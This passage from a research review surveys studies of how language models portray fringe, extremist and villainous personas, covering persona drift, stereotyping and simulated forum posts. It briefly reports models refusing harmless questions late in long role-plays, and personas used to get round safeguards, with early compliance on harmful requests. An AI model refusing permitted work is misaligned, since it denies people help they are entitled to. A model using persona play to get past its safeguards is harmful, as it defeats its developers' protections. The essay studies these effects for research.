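The experiment reduced every issue to two sides and asked for single statements on the one issue where the persona dissented, so it couldn't show whether a liberal hawk would stay liberal on everything else. The models are also old, but later work finds the same tendency towards stereotypes. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares simulated answers with the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among people in the survey, but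 60 to 69 percent among simulated respondents. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5 percent among people and up to 67 percent among simulated respondents.

A simple case shows how this removes dissenters. Suppose two camps of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and answers split evenly overall. The share of variation that the camps explain is then the square of the gap between their rates of answering yes. If that share is 10 percent, the gap is about 32 points, so the camps split roughly 66 to 34 and 34 to 66, and about a third of each camp sides with the other. If the share is 65 percent, the gap is about 81 points, and only about one member in ten sides with the other camp.

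*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) used real people instead of constructed ones, with first-person backstories based on respondents to seven Pew surveys. Many of the backstories included stances unusual for that kind of person. Three small open models then predicted each respondent's answers. From the backstory alone, the models were right 27 to 29 percent of the time. On politics, all three scored exactly 13.8 percent. Three different models are unlikely to get the same score by reasoning about each person, but they would if they all gave every respondent the same answer.

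Chu and colleagues then tested a training method meant to preserve such quirks. It adds a compact numerical summary of the person to the written backstory, and over several rounds of questions it adjusts that summary to favour the person's real answers over the alternatives. On people who were not in the training data, accuracy rose to between 38 and 41 percent, so the models still got most answers wrong. On politics, one model went from 13.8 to 48.4 percent, while another averaged 30.8 percent with a spread between runs of 23 points. The first model's gain could mean that it had learned to recognise unusual people or that it had switched from a rare answer to a common one for everybody, and individual accuracy doesn't show which happened.

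These studies apply directly to dissenting communities, at least American ones. They apply less directly to a dissenter inside a fringe group, because a model has much less information about what is typical of, say, monarchists. It may have no strong stereotype for the dissenter to conflict with, or it may have a stereotype and no other information about the group.

### Self-serving and villainous characters

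A persona can also be unsympathetic because of its character, regardless of its beliefs. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 18 model versions play 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. The levels are moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*; flawed but good people; egoists, who put their own interests first; and villains, who set out to do harm. In each prompt, the researchers told the model that it was an expert actor and gave it a character profile and a scene.

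A language model then listed every point at which the portrayal contradicted the character's traits, and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

$$S = 5 - 0.5\,D - 0.1\,D_m + 0.15\,T$$

where $D$ is the sum of the ratings, $D_m$ the highest single rating and $T$ the number of times the character speaks. A villain who speaks six times and commits lapses rated 4 and 2 scores 5 − 3 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 2.5.

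Average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop, 0.43, was between flawed but good characters and egoists, and every model that Yi and colleagues compared on those two groups did worse on the egoists. Villains, who are malicious as well as selfish, scored only 0.09 lower than egoists. The pattern held for both first-person and third-person prompts, and letting models reason before they answered didn't help. Speaking four more times would raise a character's score by about as much as the whole gap between paragons and villains, so the comparison depends on characters at each level speaking about equally often.

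The clearest evidence of what goes wrong comes from models' versions of a scene in a fantasy novel. Maeve, a queen who relies on charm and deceit, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid and calculating king. In the original, she changes her appearance to seduce him, and he turns her down. In Claude Opus 4.1's version, Maeve calls him an arrogant fool, he threatens to send her back in pieces, and they end up shouting. GLM-4.6, which had the highest score for villains, kept most of the verbal sparring and flattery. Yi and colleagues found that open aggression replaced manipulation in other scenes too, and they suspect that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than ordinary anger.

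The model both sanitizes and caricatures Maeve. She is dangerous because she is pleasant, so a version who can't deceive anyone is milder, even if she shouts. The shouting exaggerates what people expect of a villain. A program that scores posts for hostility would miss the sanitizing, since the simulated Maeve is more hostile than the original. The same error would matter in simulating an extremist recruiter. A real recruiter might ask a lonely teenager about school and offer friendship for weeks before mentioning an enemy. A simulated recruiter who opens with abuse would teach a youth worker to watch for the wrong behavior.

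Safety training doesn't explain all the results, though. Models were penalised most for negative traits on average (3.41, against 3.16 for positive ones, where higher is worse), and the villains' most penalised traits were hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. But loyal villains drew an average penalty of 3.74, more than manipulative villains (3.39) or cruel ones (3.33), and loyal paragons drew 3.43. No developer trains a model to avoid loyalty. The figure for loyal villains is uncertain because there were only 23 of them, but it matters here because loyalty to comrades is a large part of what holds an extremist group together. Some of the best portrayals were of loud, violent men, such as Francis Begbie in *Trainspotting*, who drew a penalty of only 1.29.

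Yi and colleagues point out that Claude models, known for their safety training, rank lower at playing villains than in general conversation. This fits their explanation but doesn't test it, because models from different companies differ in many other ways. A test would compare versions of the same model before and after safety training. *Personascope*, an unfinished project published on the forum LessWrong, found that models differed in how deeply they adopted the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, with Claude at the shallow end and GPT-4.1 at the deep end. But Claude received the persona during the conversation, while GPT-4.1 received it in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and this may explain some of the difference.

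The study's fictional setting limits how far its results apply to real groups. Novelists make villains easy for readers to understand, and the profile in the prompt explicitly calls the character cruel or deceitful. Real members of fringe groups seldom see themselves that way. A mother who refuses vaccines believes she is protecting her child, and she would probably count as flawed but good on the study's scale, a category that models played nearly as well as paragons. The models' difficulty with egoists is more relevant to people who profit from a fringe community, such as a seller of fake cures who doesn't believe in them.

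The judge is a language model and may share the weaknesses of the models it scored, though it did identify the problem in Maeve's scene. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also assigned the characters' moral levels and traits. The models all date from 2025 or earlier.

### Extremists written as extreme from the start

The experiments so far tested what a model would do with a persona. Chen and colleagues had a different aim when they put "extremists" among 104 simulated people, and they wrote the extremists' answers into the prompt. In simulations of a congressional election, a financial crisis and an epidemic, each person exchanged messages with about six neighbours over up to five rounds, then answered a survey on a seven-point scale. In a fourth setting, pairs of agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or betray.

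In the election, five extremists moved the group's average answers towards their own by about 2.8 to 2.9 points when the agents ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3.6-Plus, but by 0.9 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's agents moved almost as far as the others in the first round, by 2.5 points, and then mostly moved back towards their earlier answers. Chen and colleagues found no refusals or disclaimers that would explain this. If the choice of model can cut the effect by two thirds, the experiment measures how language models react to insistent text and gives little guidance on how voters react to zealots.

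In the financial crisis setting, the group shifted by 2.80 points with one extremist and by 2.83 with ten. Change in all three opinion settings was measured from a single survey taken before the agents interacted, with no comparison group that went through the same rounds without an extremist. The agents kept diaries of their beliefs and reread them each round, with a description of the crisis in view. Some of the shift might therefore have happened without any extremist, which would help explain why the number of extremists made so little difference.

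The cooperation game did have such a comparison. With GPT-5.5, agents cooperated 95.4 percent of the time without extremists and 83.0 percent with them. The extremists' own betrayals account for roughly 4.6 points of the 12.4-point drop. The rest came from ordinary agents who stopped cooperating, and sample exchanges show them growing wary of neighbours who kept betraying them.

The extremist characters do not resemble anyone in particular. For the epidemic setting, the researchers told the model to combine the strongest parts of several radical outlooks: hatred of vaccines, resistance to any limit on freedom, distrust of every institution, and a duty to spread alarming rumours. Real opponents of vaccination fall into distinct profiles, which the prompt merges into one person. That person must also be loud, emotionally intense and persuasive. The researchers wrote this caricature themselves,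 and they also removed variation within the group by giving all the extremists in a setting the same profile. In the cooperation game, the extremist betrays everyone, whereas members of real extremist movements often make great sacrifices for one another.

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had six models answer a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 invented people, then kept the personas whose answers were most extreme. When these personas judged whether posts were harmful, overall accuracy hardly changed, but on political content they tended to defend their own side. This doesn't show that the personas resemble real people on the political extremes, because the same models produced both the questionnaire answers and the judgements.

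Simulations like that of Chen and colleagues are still useful for learning about simulators. Anyone who builds an artificial forum should test how easily one insistent member can sway it, and should repeat the run on several models. The results may also suggest hypotheses to test on people. In the epidemic, for instance, extremists had the most influence when they held the best-connected positions and agents could stop spreading a message after a while. But we can't learn anything about extremists from the simulation, because the agents playing them were instructed not to budge. Chen and colleagues warn that treating such results as evidence about real societies may reinforce misleading assumptions about social groups.

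A scholar of extremism would want to know which arguments a member finds hard to answer, what he concedes in private, and why some members leave. A simulation can address those questions only if the prompt leaves the answers open, so that the persona can waver. The researcher then has to determine whether the persona wavers for reasons that would move a real member or because the model is reverting to its default behavior.

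## Whether a persona holds over a long conversation

People argue with fringe personas more than with most others. A health worker who practices with a simulated vaccine refuser will spend much of the conversation trying to change the refuser's mind. The model can drop the persona's views under this pressure, but it can also slide gradually out of its assigned role without any argument, which researchers call persona drift.

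### Scoring consistency

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, define three scores that run from 0 to 1. A second language model acts as judge. $J(x,y)$ is 1 if the judge finds text $y$ consistent with text $x$, and 0 if it doesn't. For a persona description $P$ and replies $r_1$ to $r_T$,

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t) \qquad C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

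Prompt-to-line consistency, $C_{\text{prompt}}$, is the share of replies that fit the description. Line-to-line consistency, $C_{\text{line}}$, compares each reply with all the earlier ones and counts it only if it contradicts none of them. Q&A consistency uses $K$ questions whose answers, $a_k$, follow from the description. After every reply, a model answers the questions again from the conversation so far, giving $\hat{a}_{t,k}$, and the score is the share of these answers that match:

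$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat{a}_{t,k})$$

Suppose a model plays the nurse from the invented forum. In her description, she has refused vaccines since her son's seizure and distrusts the health service. The two test questions are whether she would vaccinate her children and whether she trusts the service. She gives four replies in a short conversation with a health worker.

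| Reply, paraphrased | Fits the description | Fits earlier replies | Test answers that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. After her son's seizure, she won't let those liars inject her children again | yes | – | 2 of 2 |
| 2. She is an only child, so nobody helped her when he was ill | yes | yes | 2 of 2 |
| 3. Her sister keeps nagging her to vaccinate, and she won't | yes | no | 2 of 2 |
| 4. She still thinks the service lies, but she will book the measles vaccine | no | no | 1 of 2 |
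| Score | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

The contradiction about the sister is a plain error, since people don't forget whether they have a sister. The fourth reply is harder to judge. It lowers all three scores, and it would lower them by the same amount whether the health worker had just given the nurse an excellent reason or only asked about the weather.

The judge in the study agreed with human raters about 80 percent of the time, and the raters agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. For Q&A consistency in casual conversation, however, the judge agreed with human raters only 49.6 percent of the time, which is about chance.

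Abdulhai and colleagues scored three small open models playing chat partners, students and therapy patients in dialogues of 10 to 60 turns. In casual conversation, Llama 8B's replies almost never contradicted one another (a score of 0.99), but only 62 percent of them fitted the persona description it was given. A simulated community member can therefore stay consistent with itself while departing from its assigned persona.

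The researchers then trained Llama by reinforcement learning, rewarding each reply according to how well the judge thought it fit the persona description. Prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5 percent in casual conversation, 37.6 percent in therapy and 20.6 percent in lessons, and it stayed high in longer dialogues. Training on example replies improved consistency less. Some improvement was to be expected because the training rewarded the same score used in the test, but human raters who read ten of the new dialogues also found them more consistent.

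None of the personas was fringe, but the therapy patients are a fair analogy because, like a member of a fringe community, a depressed patient has an outlook that alignment training discourages and a conversation partner who wants to change it. Abdulhai and colleagues note that simulated patients tend to be "cured" after a few turns.

### How personas fade

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. They cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the model the same test questions after each cut. As the dialogues went on, the models lost the characters' knowledge, style and personality and became more like the same models with no persona. Every dialogue was short enough for the model to read in full, so it still had the character description.

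Models drifted out of character faster when users asked for recipes or travel plans than when users interviewed the character about itself. Early on, models with a persona complied with more harmful requests than models without one, but later they refused more. In the interviews, they also began to refuse harmless questions. A simulated extremist might therefore talk freely at the start of a long interview and decline to answer near the end.

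Newer models also drift. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Four judges rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Over 28 turns, half of them the student's, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6, although the friend never disputed anything. Part of the fall may be natural, since a student who has already described losing his homework doesn't need to describe it again. The study had no real students for comparison.

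The researchers tried several ways to slow the drift. Sending the whole description again at three points left the final score at 13.2, and a two-sentence reminder left it at 10.9. The best method, which kept the score at 18.9, used a separate model to compare the student's recent behaviour with his first four turns and write specific corrections. This method can also tone down a trait that the persona overplays. But it corrects toward the model's own first four turns, so it would preserve a caricature that was there from the start.

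One explanation that Leins and colleagues cite is that the persona description loses influence as the conversation grows. In the prompt formula given earlier, $c = p + m + q + r$, the description $p$ stays the same length while the memory $m$ gets longer. Another is that models learn in training to agree with the people they talk to, which would especially weaken a persona whose views nearly everyone rejects.

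A model can also keep a persona's opinions but stop speaking as that persona. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) distinguishes an identity that the conversation still contains from one that speaks as "I". A model playing a lapsed nurse might still describe her distrust of doctors correctly, but as an assistant explaining someone else's views. A questionnaire about her beliefs could miss the change.

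### Debaters who slide towards the model's own view

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, ran debates among a Republican, a Democrat and a third agent told only "You are an American", whose answers indicated the model's own leanings. The agents discussed gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, and after each round they rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10 outside the conversation. The partisans moved towards the third agent's position, even when that agent wasn't in the debate. The model leaned towards the Democrats on every topic but immigration, so the Republicans shifted the most on those topics.

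Simulated Republicans who debated each other also became more moderate. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with a study by Sara Hobolt and colleagues, in which real English voters became more polarised after discussing policy with people of the same party. If fringe personas behave like the simulated Republicans, a forum of them would become more moderate by itself, and a scholar studying how members radicalise one another would miss that process.

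To test whether the model's leanings caused the movement, the researchers had Mistral 7B answer 100 political questions as a Republican, 20 times each, and fine-tuned it on the 2,000 answers. The debaters kept their old descriptions, but all shifted towards Republican views. This is strong evidence that the model's leanings caused the movement, though the models date from 2023. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a later study with Llama 3.2, shows the same movement in a Republican agent on climate change.

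Newer models differ more from one another. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) paired models as supporter and opponent in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, and had each model rate its own stance after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral in both roles, and some GPT opponents ended up more supportive. Grok 4.1 kept a strongly supportive stance, but it also leaned towards support when it had no assigned side, so the supporter role may have required little change.

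The conversation partner also affected where a model's replies ended up. Ko and Geiping used embeddings to compare a model's end point when it debated a copy of itself with its end point when it debated another model. With another model, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual end point, and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about a quarter. A researcher who tests a fringe persona against only one simulated opponent may therefore be measuring the opponent's influence as much as the persona's stability.

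### Questions with a right answer

Suresh (2025), in *Two-Faced Social Agents*, assigned 15 personas of low, middle or high socioeconomic status to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each persona answered 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, under three imagined testing conditions. GPT-5 and Gemini answered every question correctly in every role, and GPT-5's written reasoning did not reflect the role either. Claude's poorer personas scored higher than its richer ones (95 against 91 percent), the reverse of the pattern among real test-takers, and a repeat with 45 personas gave the same result.

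GPT-5's answers were uniform across roles only in the mathematics. On 16 questions about preferences, such as how much risk to take or how to spend a windfall, all three models' answers differed by role. Suresh did not test fringe personas or long conversations, but many fringe beliefs concern facts that a model knows. A flat-earther persona might give a convincing opinion of astronomers but assume a round Earth when asked to estimate a flight time from Sydney to Santiago.

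### The default assistant inside the model

Interpretability researchers have looked inside models for the assistant that personas fall back to. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three open models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant or a ghost. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it writes, and averaged them for each character. The characters differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical figures to the ordinary assistant. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activations minus the average across the characters. In two of the three models, "zealot" was among the five roles least like the assistant.

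Adding to the activations along this axis pushes a model towards its default. When prompted to play an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt harmful businesses, the unmodified Llama suggested vandalism and cyberattacks. With its activations shifted, it suggested boycotts and complaints to regulators. This is sanitizing in the sense used here, because the persona kept its cause but was no longer extremist.

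Lu and colleagues also built a milder intervention, activation capping, which acts only when a model strays too far:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations, $v$ for the axis and $\tau$ for a threshold. The formula raises the activations' component along the axis, $\langle h, v\rangle$, to $\tau$ if it is below $\tau$, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on prompts that use a persona to get round safeguards, without lowering scores on tests of ability. If developers built capping into commercial models, zealots would probably become harder to simulate.

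The same study also found that models with no assigned persona stayed close to the assistant when users asked for help with code or writing, but drifted away from it when users described emotional distress or pressed the model about its own nature. The latest user message alone explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. These results would explain why Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw personas fade faster when users asked for practical help. They also suggest that the nurse persona would last longer if the health worker asked about her son's illness than if he asked her to summarise a leaflet.

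### How steady a persona should be

A perfectly steady persona may be less faithful than one that wavers. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats identity as fixed and may penalise reasonable changes of mind. The digital-twin results described earlier also imply that people repeat their own answers only about 82 percent of the time. Rewarding a model for fitting the description could teach it to caricature the persona by bringing the description into every reply, and none of the three consistency scores would detect this.

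People with fringe beliefs do change their minds. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of conspiracy believers revised their beliefs after sustained argument with an AI, with effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. Larger changes were associated with factual argument, and rapport or appeals to empathy did not explain them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found smaller effects in two experiments on recent events, including the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by about 7 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with people who had chatted with the model about something irrelevant. A conspiracist persona is therefore unrealistic if it never changes its mind or if it always recants after three messages.

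Models also simulate changes of opinion inaccurately. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Each person read three Reddit comments per topic and answered again. Six models then simulated every participant from a profile that included demographics, personality and the person's real starting view.

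With that starting view, five of the six models showed no overall bias, but their individual errors averaged between 0.64 and 0.82 points on a five-point scale. People usually kept their original view but moved further when they did change, while the models made frequent small shifts and generally gave too many neutral answers. A simulated sect member who followed this pattern would concede a little to every argument, whereas a real one might concede nothing for months and then leave the sect.

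The participants also disagreed about which comments were convincing. Each model ranked much the same comments highest regardless of whom it was simulating, and its rankings were almost unrelated to that person's. The simulations therefore miss the variety in a group's reasons for changing their minds, even where the final opinions look right. Removing the demographic and personality details did not consistently change accuracy.

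When the models had to guess the starting views as well, all six failed. Pohl and colleagues infer that errors can build up over many rounds of a simulation, even if the first round starts from real data, because each later round starts from opinions the model produced in the one before. They call this risk simulation drift. They tested only one round and no fringe topics. The risk is probably greater for fringe groups, because researchers seldom have members' real starting views.

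Models are also too easily swayed by other people's opinions. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 open models with 341 people who rated statements about immigration or fuel, saw others' ratings and could then revise their own. The gap between a person's first rating and the others' average correlated with that person's change at about 0.32, compared with 0.44 to 0.55 for most of the models. A fringe persona surrounded by mainstream ones would probably conform too readily.

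*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that models were easier to persuade when they played a person in the first person than when they judged an argument's effect on someone else. Models agreed only slightly with people about which arguments worked (0.08 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). People responded more to new information and assertive language, while models responded more to formatting and closeness to the topic. A well-formatted argument might therefore persuade a simulated conspiracist but not a real one.

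Training on real speech may make a persona more consistent without keeping its opinions stable. In *Point of Order*, fine-tuning on records of civic meetings reduced the average change in simulated speakers' recognisability between early and late turns from 0.128 to 0.080. Some fine-tuned speakers became more recognisable as the meeting went on, perhaps because the model had more context or because it had begun to exaggerate.

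The debunking experiments suggest a way to separate drift from persuasion. A researcher could have the same fringe persona hold two conversations of equal length, one with someone who argues against its belief and one with someone who talks about something else. Any loss of belief in the unrelated conversation would be drift, as with the student whose symptoms faded while he chatted to a friend. The researcher could then compare the extra loss in the conversation with arguments to the roughly 7 points found in people. Repeating the test with many personas could show whether, as among real believers, some change their belief a lot and others not at all.

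## Simulated posts against what communities wrote

Many fringe communities avoid pollsters but post constantly, so researchers can compare a model's replies with those in old threads. They can show the model whatever a member was responding to, ask for a reply in that member's voice, and compare it with what the member wrote. Most studies of this kind use ordinary partisans or large forums. A few come closer to the fringe, using a pro-Trump forum that Reddit later banned, a site that leaned towards the alt-right, or texts by the Islamic State and by incels.

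### Replies by partisans on X

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,186 people who had argued on X about the 2024 American presidential election. Six models, a larger and a smaller one from each of the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families, replied to the same tweets these people had replied to. In one condition, the prompt described the person only by a number for political leaning, from −1 (Democratic) to +1 (Republican). In the other, it gave the person's username, profile text and 30 past tweets instead.

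A separate program classed every reply, real or simulated, as pro-Republican (+1), neutral (0) or pro-Democratic (−1). It also classed at least 50 past tweets by each person. People whose average was above 0.25 counted as Republican, those below −0.25 as Democratic, and the rest as neutral. For $R$ replies by people in group $g$ (+1, 0 or −1), where $s_k$ is the class of reply $k$, ideological consistency is

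$$1 - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R}\frac{|g - s_k|}{2}$$

Suppose Republican users wrote ten replies, of which five were pro-Republican, four neutral and one pro-Democratic. Each neutral reply counts as half a point of deviation and the pro-Democratic one as a full point, so the consistency is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. If a model simulating the same users writes nine pro-Republican replies and one neutral one, it scores 0.95. A perfect simulation would also score 0.70, so the model's higher consistency makes it less faithful. For neutral users, the score can't fall below 0.5, because no reply is more than one step from neutral.

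Given only a user's political leaning, DeepSeek wrote pro-Republican replies for Republican users about 45 percent of the time. Given past tweets, it did so 95 percent of the time. But its share of neutral replies for neutral users fell from 71 percent to 13 percent, which lowered consistency for those users from about 0.86 to 0.57.

The table gives the share of all replies in each class, calculated from the published counts, for the larger model in each family.

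| Replies by | Pro-Democratic | Neutral | Pro-Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| DeepSeek, leaning only | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| DeepSeek, past tweets | 63% | 8% | 29% |
| Mistral, leaning only | 22% | 57% | 21% |
| Mistral, past tweets | 61% | 13% | 26% |
| Gemini, leaning only | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Gemini, past tweets | 42% | 36% | 22% |

When given only each person's leaning, DeepSeek almost reproduced the overall split of replies but often assigned them to the wrong people. Its results were close to those of a simulation of 100 people that kept the real split and assigned replies at random. When given past tweets, the models put most partisans on the correct side but produced almost no neutral replies, which make up almost half of the real ones. Gemini was the only model whose totals moved closer to the real ones with past tweets.

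Adding a user's past tweets to the prompt also made the models' replies more abusive. Perspective, a widely used program that scores rudeness and abuse from 0 to 1, rated about 5 percent of the real replies above 0.6, the threshold for counting as toxic. All the models wrote few toxic replies when the prompt gave only a user's leaning, but the two Google models often exceeded the human rate when it included past tweets. Nudo and colleagues also ranked each simulated reply by toxicity against the 30 tweets in its prompt. Most models' replies tended to fall in the more toxic half, and many of the Google models' replies were at least as toxic as the worst of the 30. A user with one angry tweet among the 30 could thus be simulated as always angry.

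The simulated partisans also used more emojis and hashtags than real ones. Among real pro-Democratic replies, 13 percent contained an emoji and 4 percent a hashtag. When DeepSeek simulated these replies using past tweets, the figures were 66 and 71 percent. Rainbow emojis appeared nearly 20 times as often as in the real replies, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often. But DeepSeek slightly underused some hashtags that mock an opponent, such as #oldmantrump. A simulated fringe forum might also have too many slogans and too few of the members' own insults, because outsiders know a movement's official slogans best.

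One published pair of replies shows a mistake that none of these measures would detect. A Biden supporter had told protest voters to wake up before the country lost its democracy. The real reply told the supporter to wake up before voting for Biden and losing their rights. The simulated reply, by the smaller Google model, began with "Exactly!" and then called Biden a menace, so it took the right side for its persona but agreed with an opponent.

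### Why more context produced more caricature

Nudo and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to give extra weight to slogans and party labels because these words strongly predict the text around them. They did not test this, and the basic training objective penalises a model that uses a word 20 times too often. Later training to follow instructions is a more likely cause. The prompt told the model to let the person's profile guide its tone and priorities, and a model that does this in every reply will be more partisan than someone who sometimes just makes a joke. Similarly, when Michailidis and colleagues deleted details about a person's loves and hates from their survey personas, the exaggeration decreased.

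The choice of tweets probably contributed too. All 30 came from a collection about the election, so the model had no examples of what the person wrote on other subjects. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that people's general tweet histories might have given different results. A simulation of a fringe forum based only on posts about its cause would have the same problem.

The two prompts also differ in more than length. One describes a person with a number between −1 and 1, which is unusual, and the smaller DeepSeek model sometimes responded with remarks about the prompt instead of a tweet. Some of the neutral replies in that condition may therefore come from models that had not taken on the persona. Giving models 1, 5, 15 and 30 tweets would show whether caricature grows steadily with context or appears as soon as the model recognises a partisan.

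More context helped in some ways. It brought the models' vocabulary closer to people's and made the two Google models use fewer hashtags, though still far more than people did. In both conditions, the models seemed more inventive than people over a few tweets but more repetitive over many, which is a measurable case of flattening.

The paper reports that models distorted right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. It suggests that safety training may treat some political positions as closer to harmful content than others, but it doesn't test this. The distortion may also arise because many models lean towards the Democrats by default. A Republican persona is then further from how the model usually writes, so the model may rely more on the traits that distinguish Republicans. If so, the distortion should be worse for a monarchist or a flat-earther.

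The published counts make this asymmetry less clear. When given past tweets, all six models wrote fewer pro-Republican replies than the real users did and at least twice as many pro-Democratic ones. Most of the neutral users that DeepSeek turned into partisans seem to have become Democrats. So the simulated Republicans may have been more distorted than the simulated Democrats, while the simulated debate as a whole moved left.

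The program that classified the replies may also exaggerate the difference between models and people. It counts a reply as neutral unless the reply openly supports a side, and people often don't state their side because their followers already know it.

### Dissenters in partisan forums

Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, tested whether a model could reproduce a forum's internal critics. They used two Reddit communities from the 2016 election, r/The_Donald and r/HillaryClinton. From each thread, they removed one person's comment and had GPT-4 write a replacement, given the rest of the thread and that person's comments from the year before.

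In the Clinton forum, 11.0 percent of the people had a history of opposing the forum's own candidate, as did 22.3 percent in the Trump forum. Opposition nearly vanished from GPT-4's versions of both forums. When the researchers replaced the real histories with invented ones that strongly opposed the candidate, GPT-4 still opposed the candidate in fewer than 30 percent of the comments, while invented supportive histories produced support in more than half.

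The real comments were mostly neutral about the candidates, so a faithful simulation would contain little open dissent too. The test with invented histories is the stronger evidence, because the model had a clear instruction and usually did not follow it. GPT-4 also classified the comments, so any tendency to miss veiled dissent would affect the results.

GPT-4 used violent language in about 1 percent of comments or fewer, which Cirulli and colleagues expected, given how OpenAI trains it. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) lists difficulty with toxic behaviour among the known weaknesses of simulated social media. The toxic replies in the X study appeared only when the prompt contained a person's own tweets, and mostly with certain models, so simulations are not consistently too polite or too rude. In both the X and Reddit studies, the people who didn't fit the camp disappeared. Neutral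 users became partisans in the X simulations, and critics became supporters or fell silent in the Reddit ones.

### A community's usual mood and its reaction to one story

The studies so far imitated individuals, but Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, tested whether models can predict how a whole community reacts to a news story. They collected 9,947 comments from 207 Reddit communities on 2,166 news articles about Covid-19, all from 2020. For each post, they kept up to five of the highest-voted direct replies.

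Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote one comment for each post under each of three prompts. The first prompt gave only the headline and the first 500 characters of the article. The second added the community's name. The third also included the community's description of itself and an instruction to reason step by step about the community's values. GPT-5 then labelled the tone of every comment, real and simulated, with one adjective such as "sarcastic" or "worried", and each adjective counted as a positive, negative or neutral attitude. Three human judges checked a sample of these labels and accepted about 96 percent.

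Information about the community made the models better at ranking communities from the most negative to the most positive, and at predicting which communities had similar tones. But it barely improved their predictions of how a community would react to a particular story. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the tone right 63 percent of the time with no community information, 62 percent with the name and 60 percent with the fullest prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 59 to 63 percent with the name, then slipped to 62 with the fullest prompt. Picking tones at random scored 40 percent, and using the tone of the most popular real comment scored 68.

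A model's profile of a community can improve while its predictions for individual stories don't. Suppose a community reacts badly to seven stories in ten, and a model simulates bad reactions at the same rate but to stories chosen at random. Its profile of the community would be perfect, but it would predict the reaction correctly for only 58 percent of stories on average (0.7² + 0.3²).

Sarcasm followed this pattern. About 22 percent of the real comments were sarcastic, compared with 37 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's comments without community information and 22 percent with the fullest prompt. Although the overall rate now matched, the model did not use sarcasm in the same places as real commenters, and the share of its comments whose tone matched any of the real ones fell from 36 to 31 percent.

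A community's name can't help much in predicting how its reactions differ between stories, because the name is the same for every story. A reaction also depends on things the prompt left out, such as what the mayor promised last month or what the forum was already arguing about. The models also generated too many negative reactions to stories that the community had received neutrally or well.

The simulated comments had a narrower range of tones. The real comments used 328 different tones and the simulated ones between 112 and 139, depending on the model and the prompt. Part of this gap exists because there were more than four times as many real comments. Taking only the most popular real comment on each post gives about as many comments as the models wrote. These used 206 tones, so the simulated comments still had about 55 to 70 percent as many.

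Adding community information to the prompt brought the simulated tones closer to the real ones for some communities and further away for others. The table shows how many communities had a better or worse match after each change to the prompt; the rest stayed the same.

| Change to the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro, better / worse | Gemini 3.1 Pro, better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the name | 79 / 85 | 95 / 75 |
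| Then adding the description and reasoning | 59 / 93 | 53 / 86 |
| Both changes together | 71 / 103 | 88 / 88 |

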